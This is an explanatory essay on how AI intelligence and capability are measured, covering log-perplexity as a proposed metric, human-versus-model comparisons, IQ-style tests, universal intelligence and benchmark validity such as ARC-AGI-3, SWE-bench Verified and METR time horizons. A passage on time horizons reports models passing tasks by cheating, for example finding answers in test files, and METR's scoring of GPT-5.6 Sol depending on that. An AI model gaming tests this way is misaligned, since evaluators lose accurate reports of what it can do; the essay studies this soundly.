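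The effect is visible in OpenAI's own figures. Zvi points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same score as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 more than twice the AGI score of GPT-4. If log-perplexity were a model's IQ, OpenAI's models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, would hardly have become more intelligent between 2023 and late 2025.

Ivanov estimated how much progress the measure misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted the formula

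ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date,

where ECI is the model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The formula explained 90% of the variation in those scores. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. In other words, if two base models predict text equally well and developers release the finished versions a year apart, the later one should score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, and 6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%.

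This result partly supports Pachocki, since about half of the progress went together with better prediction. But it also means a limit on perplexity might only halve the speed of progress. At Epoch's original rate of 5 points per doubling, a gain of 6.9 points a year would still make time horizons about 2.6 times longer annually. The slowdown could be even smaller if developers responded to a limit by spending more on later training. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to models like OpenAI's, whose parameters are secret, or that it would hold if such a limit existed.

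### Comparing one developer's models with another's

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total error of 200. The first model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.8. The second splits it into 200 longer tokens and scores 1.0. Measuring the error in bits and dividing it by the number of bytes removes the difference:

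bits per byte = 200 ÷ (ln 2 × 1,000) ≈ 0.29 for both models.

Even OpenAI's own series may have this problem. Zvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o, which roughly doubled the number of distinct tokens. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so uncorrected scores would hide some of the improvement after GPT-4.

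Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested using bits per byte in future. PYMNTS cites his objection that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable, but in the statement Zvi reproduces, he "fully" supports OpenAI's initiative. He also published a score that can be compared with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* dates Suleyman's statement to 23 November, a day after Pachocki's proposal.

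Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case. Other developers would need a shared set of texts that none of their models had trained on. Ivanov used only texts from after his models' knowledge cutoffs. This method would also work for closed models if their developers ran the test or let an auditor run it.

### Low error with wrong answers

PYMNTS also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. This probably refers to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), which came out in February and so wasn't a reply to OpenAI. They studied models copying strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a language model of a common type can copy some string confidently and correctly however long it gets, it must copy other strings wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity.

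This can happen because perplexity averages the error over all tokens. Suppose a model has to copy 999 zeros followed by a one. It gives each zero a probability of 99.9% but gives the one at the end only 5%, so it writes a zero there and gets the copy wrong. Its log-perplexity is still (999 × 0.001 + 3.0) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.004. Veličković and colleagues found the same pattern, with some noise, when they asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to copy strings like this.

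Perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models, because it rewards well-judged confidence as well as correct answers. For yes-or-no questions that a model always answers with the same confidence c, and gets right a share a of the time,

log-perplexity = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident scores 0.47. One that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident scores better, at 0.42, although it makes more mistakes.

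These results show that low perplexity doesn't prove that a particular answer is right. They are weaker evidence against OpenAI's proposal, because Pachocki doesn't claim that perplexity measures performance on any particular task. In the yes-or-no example, the more accurate model would also have had the better score if its confidence had matched its accuracy.

### The unknown floor

No model can reach a log-perplexity of 0 on real code, because programmers make arbitrary choices. If half of them would call a variable "total" and the other half "sum", even a perfect predictor can give each name only a 50% chance, for an error of 0.69 on that token. The average of this unavoidable error over a whole text is the floor, and Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know its value.

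The position of the floor affects how impressive an improvement is. If it is at 0.50, then going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the avoidable error. If it is at 0.65, the same step removes 64%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Equal steps in log-perplexity therefore don't represent equal gains in intelligence. Prediction error has a true zero and equal units, but as a measure of intelligence it can at best rank models.

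### Comparing models with people

In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says he wants limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Perplexity would be a convenient basis for such limits if it could be measured in people too. In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested how well people predict text. In one experiment, participants read part of a text from the web and guessed the next token. In another, they judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and the researchers estimated a human perplexity from their answers. In both experiments, people did worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered.

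Before ChatGPT existed, a language model already had lower prediction error than people, even though it couldn't reliably hold a conversation or write a working program. It probably did better because models practise predicting tokens on trillions of examples and people hardly practise it at all, rather than because it was more intelligent. A model also gets a better score for knowing whether "big" or "large" is more common, which a reader doesn't need to know to understand the sentence.

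Someone could instead set a limit at the log-perplexity where models match people at a particular job. But this level would keep changing, because later training makes models more capable at the same log-perplexity. Ivanov estimates that a limit set at human level one year would allow models above human level the next.

Even if prediction error measured a model's intelligence perfectly, it would not help compare totals, because a million copies of a model have the same log-perplexity as one.

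## Whether humans and machines fit on one scale

Forecasts that AI will overtake human intelligence usually put animals, people and machines on a single line from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes passages in which Nick Bostrom marks points along this line, first the human baseline and later the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity. The second point can exist only if there is such a line.

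### From mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people misjudge the distances on this line, seeing the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee as about as large as the gap between an average person and Einstein. The first gap is immense and the second trivial by almost any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore go from average person to Einstein in a day.

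In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander says he found this convincing until he read Katja Grace's research on past progress in AI. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually until AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

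Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations make some brains work much worse than others. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't show the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve. Alexander adds two possibilities. The human range may be immense, with people so far beyond other animals that human ability can vary widely below Einstein's level. Or, for decades, machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average in the human range. In 2017, he thought self-driving cars fit this pattern because they reacted faster than any human driver but had more trouble with ice on the road.

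Alexander also looked for a measure that covers several species. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). So even people who agree on the numbers can disagree about which gap is bigger. Grace's evidence doesn't settle this, because years of work measure distance only if progress is steady.

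### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model of intelligence, which assumes that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Any curve showing intelligence rising over time depends on this assumption, since otherwise the vertical axis has no meaning.

The argument against a single scale defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and counts it as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. The second premise is that a system can succeed at one goal and fail at another. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car can't play chess. The third premise is that there is no right way to choose and weight the tasks needed to combine such abilities into one number. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of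 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give it a very different score.

A single underlying ability could still determine the right weights, so the argument needs a fourth premise, that no such ability exists. The support offered for this premise comes from the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have many specific abilities rather than a single all-purpose one, and from research on animals, which are often excellent at a few tasks and poor at most others.

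Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the line with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it works. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest so far. A strange intelligence can be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, and can make surprising errors even where it excels. For example, changes to a photo that people can't see can make an image classifier mislabel it. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real patterns in the data that people don't notice, which counts against critics who take such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. People are fooled by optical illusions too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

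The fourth premise is the weakest. People's scores on mental tests correlate, and in Zhu's data the average correlation between language models' benchmark scores was 0.79. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that such correlations are weak. Their argument is therefore weak against ranking language models by one score, but much stronger against putting people and models on the same scale. Verbal and visual scores can correlate at 0.9 within each group even if models score far above people on every verbal test and far below them on every visual one.

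### Measurement invariance

An IQ test contains only a few kinds of task, and most of them matter little in themselves. Hardly anyone needs to repeat digits backwards, for example. The score is informative because people who do well on these tasks tend to do well on many others. A short program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else, so its high score on that task wouldn't be evidence of other abilities.

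Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance: a test score has to mean the same thing in two different groups of test-takers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to AI with an equation much like Spearman's:

score on item i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + noise,

where αᵢ is the expected score of someone with an ability of zero and λᵢ is the item's loading. The test is invariant if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores on every item. At a minimum, α and λ must be the same in both groups.

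Suppose that people's expected score on a vocabulary test is 20 + 5 × ability, with ability in standard deviations above the human average. Language models have read far more text than any person, so suppose that their expected score is 35 + 5 × ability. A person who scores 35 is three standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 145, but a model with the same score has only average human ability. Five extra points mean one more standard deviation of ability in either group, so the test can compare members of the same group, but not people with models.

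Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers fit the equation to each group's answers and check whether the estimates differ. The comparison requires a sample from each group, and Sühr and colleagues note that it isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few base models.

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. The analogy is somewhat unfair, because a robot has no pulse to measure, while a model that solves an arithmetic problem has solved it. They accept that comparing models with people on such tests can reveal a lot about what models can do, but they object to reading the score as an amount of a human trait.

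### IQ tests given to AI

Several research groups have given models the tests anyway. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test, for six models from 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers against human norms. The table shows three of the models, with a simple average in the last column. (A full IQ would also include processing speed, which requires working with a pencil.)

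| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 112 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |

GPT-4o was better than 99.7% of people at verbal tasks and worse than 99.7% at visual ones. That combination is very rare in people, so its average of 116, which would suggest a fairly bright person, is hard to interpret. The working memory scores are even harder to interpret, because people have to remember the digits they hear, whereas a model can reread them in its prompt.

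These models are now obsolete, and the human test was already too easy for them in places. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote harder versions of the tasks, with digit sequences up to 1,600 items long, and gave them to successive Gemini and OpenAI models. The percentages of correct answers for three Gemini models were:

| Task | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |
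| Algebra puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| The same type of puzzle in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The results only weakly support Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' conclusions that models handle language much better than images, perhaps because of a fundamental limit in the models' architecture, and that the skill in the last row "remained largely stagnant". The score in that row rose by 27 points, and the gap between the two kinds of algebra puzzle disappeared. The visual tasks had only 39 to 49 questions each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Without human norms, the new test also can't show whether 80% is above or below the human average.

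Even when people and models get similar scores, they may find different things difficult. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave three psychological tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing cell of a patterned grid. People solve about 81% of the picture puzzles, according to an earlier study, but nine volunteers solved only 43% of multiple-choice puzzles that used letters and symbols. The models, by contrast, tended to do better with text than with pictures.

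In another of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. GPT-5 always had the full record, but in one version it scored only 0.63 when the boxes were shown as pictures and 0.99 when a text description was added. The people had trouble remembering their moves, while GPT-5 had trouble using a record it already had. Eleven people are too few for precise norms, but these differences are large.

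### Whether the human pattern of abilities reappears

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with people on 13 tasks from psychology experiments. The models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people. In the Stroop test, the test-taker has to name the colour a word appears in, such as blue when the word "red" appears in blue. The models read a label for the colour instead of seeing it. When word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%.

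Hou and colleagues also tested whether abilities go together in models as psychologists would expect. They sorted the tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and checked whether a model's score on one task was easier to predict with the help of the other tasks in its group. They compared these groups with all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes. Scores were not reliably easier to predict with the psychological groups than with random ones. They couldn't run the same check on people because no set of people has taken all 13 tasks. Most of the models answered without reasoning first, and the largest had 141 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models might behave differently.

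Other studies support this conclusion. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) found that abilities that are similar in people don't necessarily correlate in models. The general factor also appears in models, so they have something like the top level of the human hierarchy of abilities, but the evidence for the levels below it is poor.

Another way to check invariance is to see whether questions that are harder for people are also harder for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between human and model difficulty on most of the datasets it examined. The link is stronger for mathematics problems, where *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between how hard people rate a problem and how often models solve it. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric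 Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much they preserve varies widely between subjects and tests.

Tests of personality and attitudes transfer even less well to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't show the five personality factors found in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

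### Universal intelligence

If human tests favour human patterns of ability, a fair comparison needs a measure that doesn't start from people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard quote it in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025). Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

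Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An intelligent agent in this sense does well in many environments, especially simple ones.

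The formula applies equally to a mouse, a person or a data centre. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language can change which agent scores higher. Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, which gives the environments weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. A's total is 0.116 and B's is 0.091. In a language that swaps the two lengths, A's total is 0.041 and B's is 0.128.

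Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this problem affects the whole measure, and concluded that universal intelligence is entirely subjective. Anyone who insists that one language is the natural choice has to defend it, just as the designer of an index has to defend its weights. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment.

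The formula wouldn't help with totals even if everyone agreed on a language. No agent can score above 1, so enough copies of any agent with a positive score would have a higher total score than a perfect agent.

### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want researchers to measure generality instead of intelligence, and define it as a system's average performance across a mix of tasks. Someone who needs a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo can test it at all three without assuming it has general athletic ability. As evidence against intelligence benchmarks, they show that scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles were only weakly related to which models people preferred in blind comparisons. This shows that one puzzle benchmark is a poor guide to popularity, but a broad index can predict performance well, as Ho and colleagues' index did for METR's time horizons.

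Average performance is easier to measure than intelligence, and averaging over more tasks reduces random error. But the average depends on the mix of tasks. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average.

Dhar and colleagues also propose a second measure, because two systems can have the same average when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They plot a system's success rate against task difficulty, calculate the spread S of its successes along the difficulty axis, and define generality as 1/S. However, this rewards weak systems. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a spread of about 9.1 and a generality of 0.11. One that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond has a generality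 of 1.2, eleven times as high, although it can do nothing that the first can't. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of capability, and ranking systems on both again requires weights.

### The dominance argument

People who compare AI with humans can sometimes avoid the problem of weights by starting with single tasks. If people and a model attempt the same programming problems under the same rules, whichever solves more is better at those problems. This comparison requires a fair test and a representative group of people, but not a theory of intelligence or measurement invariance.

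If the AI is better at every task, it also ranks first overall. Let aᵢ and hᵢ be the scores of the AI and the human on task i, and wᵢ the task's weight. The AI's lead is

w₁(a₁ − h₁) + w₂(a₂ − h₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − hₙ).

When every difference is positive, the sum is positive whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. The AI is then said to dominate the human. The scores in this invented example are percentages of tasks completed:

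| | Coding | Writing | Vision | Average, equal weights | Average, vision 80% | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 70 | 90 | 73 | 85 | |
| System A | 80 | 85 | 95 | 87 | 92.5 | Ahead under any weights |
| System B | 95 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 74.5 | Depends on the weights |
| System C | 50 | 65 | 80 | 65 | 75.5 | Behind under any weights |

If coding and writing have equal weight, system B outscores the person when vision's weight is below about 58%. The weights don't change whether systems A and C outscore the person, so an uneven profile prevents a ranking only if the system is ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

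Some commentators think AI is already close to system A. Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion in 2026 that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here". He concedes that AI's abilities are uneven and that people still do better at some mental tasks, but says these advantages tend to disappear almost as quickly as people identify them. He also quotes Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking for an hour to Claude Fable 5 and then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter.

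Sosin's test covers only conversation. Smith's argument is better, because we would expect the list of human advantages to keep getting shorter if AI were on the way to dominance. AI's weakness on the visual tasks in Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' study, for example, shrank within a few model generations. But as long as anything remains on the list, someone has to decide how much it counts. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires greatly exceeding humans in "virtually all domains of interest", also leaves room for exceptions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect some exceptions to last as long as AI's architecture differs from ours.

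Dominance also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. System A's 95% for vision could be an average of 100% for reading charts and 90% for spotting missing parts, while the person scores 85% and 95%. System A no longer dominates on this longer list, because the person is better at spotting missing parts. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other when the list includes every environment a computer could simulate. Dominance is therefore possible only on a limited list of tasks, such as those employers pay for.

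The argument also extends to totals, without a unit of intelligence. If all AI systems together produced more of every kind of mental work than all people together, AI's total would be larger whatever weight or price each kind of work had. But the AI systems would have to produce all of it at the same time. Suppose that people fix 100 bugs and draft 100 contracts a day, and that all available chips together could either fix 150 bugs or draft 150 contracts a day. AI could beat people at either task alone, but if it split its chips evenly between the two, it would produce only 75 of each, fewer than people do.

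## Why a high score on a narrow skill can mislead

Comparing AI with people task by task requires no theory of intelligence, but nobody can test a model on every task that matters, so people generalise from the tests they have. When a model solves most of the problems in a coding benchmark, they conclude that it is a capable software engineer, or even that it is highly intelligent.

As with IQ tests, a high score on a narrow skill is less reliable evidence of broader ability in models than in people. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to judging models by professional exams because "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

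### Skill bought with training data

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he calls intelligence a process and skill its output.

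Suppose two chess programs have the same rating, but one learnt from ten million games and the other from a thousand. If both then play a thousand practice games of an unfamiliar board game, the program that needed less practice at chess will probably play the new game better.

Chollet's definition matters most for unfamiliar work. A company with a million similar invoices needs a system that processes invoices well, regardless of how much data the developer used to train it. But a claim that AI supplies more intelligence than people also covers work that no developer has trained a system to do.

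Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, but this doesn't show how much training each system needed.

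*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the objection that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet's own argument supports this objection, because developers can also produce skill at ARC-AGI by training their models on thousands of similar puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

The newest version of the test puts the player in a small interactive environment without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores players on action efficiency, not simply on the percentage of environments they solve. Action efficiency depends on how many moves a player needs to solve an environment on first contact. If people typically need 40 moves and a system needs 80, the system has solved the environment but learnt it less efficiently. To beat the benchmark, a system has to match or exceed human action efficiency, averaged over private environments it hasn't seen.

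When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The foundation measured the 62.7% with its standard harness, which it uses for every developer's models, so that score is comparable to the 30.16% for Opus 5. It measured the 99.9% with a harness that includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays. The higher score measures what Astra can do with that software, so it is more relevant to a customer who would use both.

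OpenAI said that Astra saturates the benchmark, while the ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation's caution is reasonable, because action efficiency counts moves but not the computing power behind each move or the training before the test. Developers had six months to train their models on similar games. If they did, some of the improvement came from that training rather than from what Chollet calls intelligence, although working out the rules of unfamiliar games is still a much broader skill than playing any one game.

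### Code that passes the tests

Coding benchmarks have an advantage over puzzles because their problems come from real work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that users reported in open-source software. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

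About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, have faulty tests. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of those 82. Their tests impose requirements that a correct solution need not meet, so the model has to meet them by luck or by remembering the original fix. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the original fixes rather than better engineering.

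Tests can also accept bad solutions. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review 296 AI-written patches for three of the benchmark's projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR used the 68% figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

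Even with this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected patches had poor style, but some broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the test score rose, but the share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly changed.

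METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. METR also found some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this evidence was weaker when it included only the models that had been the best at their release.

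*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends that benchmark designers state which work activity a test represents, the setting, what the worker must produce and what the evaluator checks. SWE-bench Verified represents bug fixing and requires a patch, but its evaluator checks only whether the patch passes certain tests. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, so a high score is also weak evidence that a model can make large changes.

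### What a time horizon measures

METR calculates a model's time horizon from a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time the task takes a skilled person:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers give b ≈ 0.58, which lets us calculate the horizon at other success rates.

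| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations from the curve, and real success rates on very short tasks may be higher. But they show why a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that a model can take over half a day of someone's job. A 50% success rate can still be very useful when the work is easy to check.

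The choice of success rate also affects how fast AI seems to improve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports, from METR's results, that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice as long at 50%, but only two minutes longer at 80%.

The estimates for individual models are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, partly because METR had too few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software and re-estimated the same models. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and the one for GPT-5 by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

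METR's original analysis averages the times of successful human attempts and leaves out the failed ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes could become about 2 hours or about 11. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

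Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans don't add equal difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

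A model's score can also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four, fails three and passes the other three by cheating, for example by finding the answer in the test files. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 57% if the evaluator drops those attempts. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below eight hours if cheating counts as failure and above eight hours otherwise. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating, and METR didn't consider its figures robust.

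METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

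Horizons may be much shorter when measured at work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Naam thinks this is because benchmark designers need tasks a computer can grade, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. The comparison isn't exact, because employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves.

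### From test to skill to job

Predicting how well a model will do a job from its benchmark score usually takes at least two steps. People infer from the score that the model has a skill, then infer that it will do the job well because people with that skill do. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that both steps can be sound and the conclusion still unjustified. He uses the term projectibility for whether a particular extension from observed cases to new ones is justified.

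The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same observations can fit generalisations that disagree about the next case. For example, a high score on SWE-bench Verified fits equally well with the claim that a model is good at software engineering and the narrower claim that it is good at short fixes to popular open-source programs. Testing the model on more problems of the same kind can't show which claim is right.

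Reynolds gives an example from law in which two high scores don't show that memos reviewed by lawyers are reliable. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos written by a product that searches for its own sources. Both results would still be possible if the search missed an important case in one memo out of five, leaving those memos seriously incomplete, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

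Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of the answers from two such tools.

The conclusion can fail even when both studies cover the same systems and the same work. Suppose that a benchmark correctly predicts which of two systems writes better drafts, and that reviewers catch 90% of all defects. With invented numbers for 1,000 drafts from each system:

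| | Defective drafts | Share caught in review | Expected to remain at 90% | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring system | 400 | 98% | 40 | 8 |
| High-scoring system | 100 | 58% | 10 | 42 |

Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defects, or 90%. But the higher-scoring system makes errors that are harder to notice, so more of them remain after review. Someone who combined the two averages would choose the wrong system.

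A firm can avoid the problem by testing the finished work directly. In another example, Reynolds imagines a law firm that tests one AI product on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. After lawyers review the resulting memos, 1 in the first group and 18 in the second still have serious defects. The firm could use the product for termination clauses without deciding whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning.

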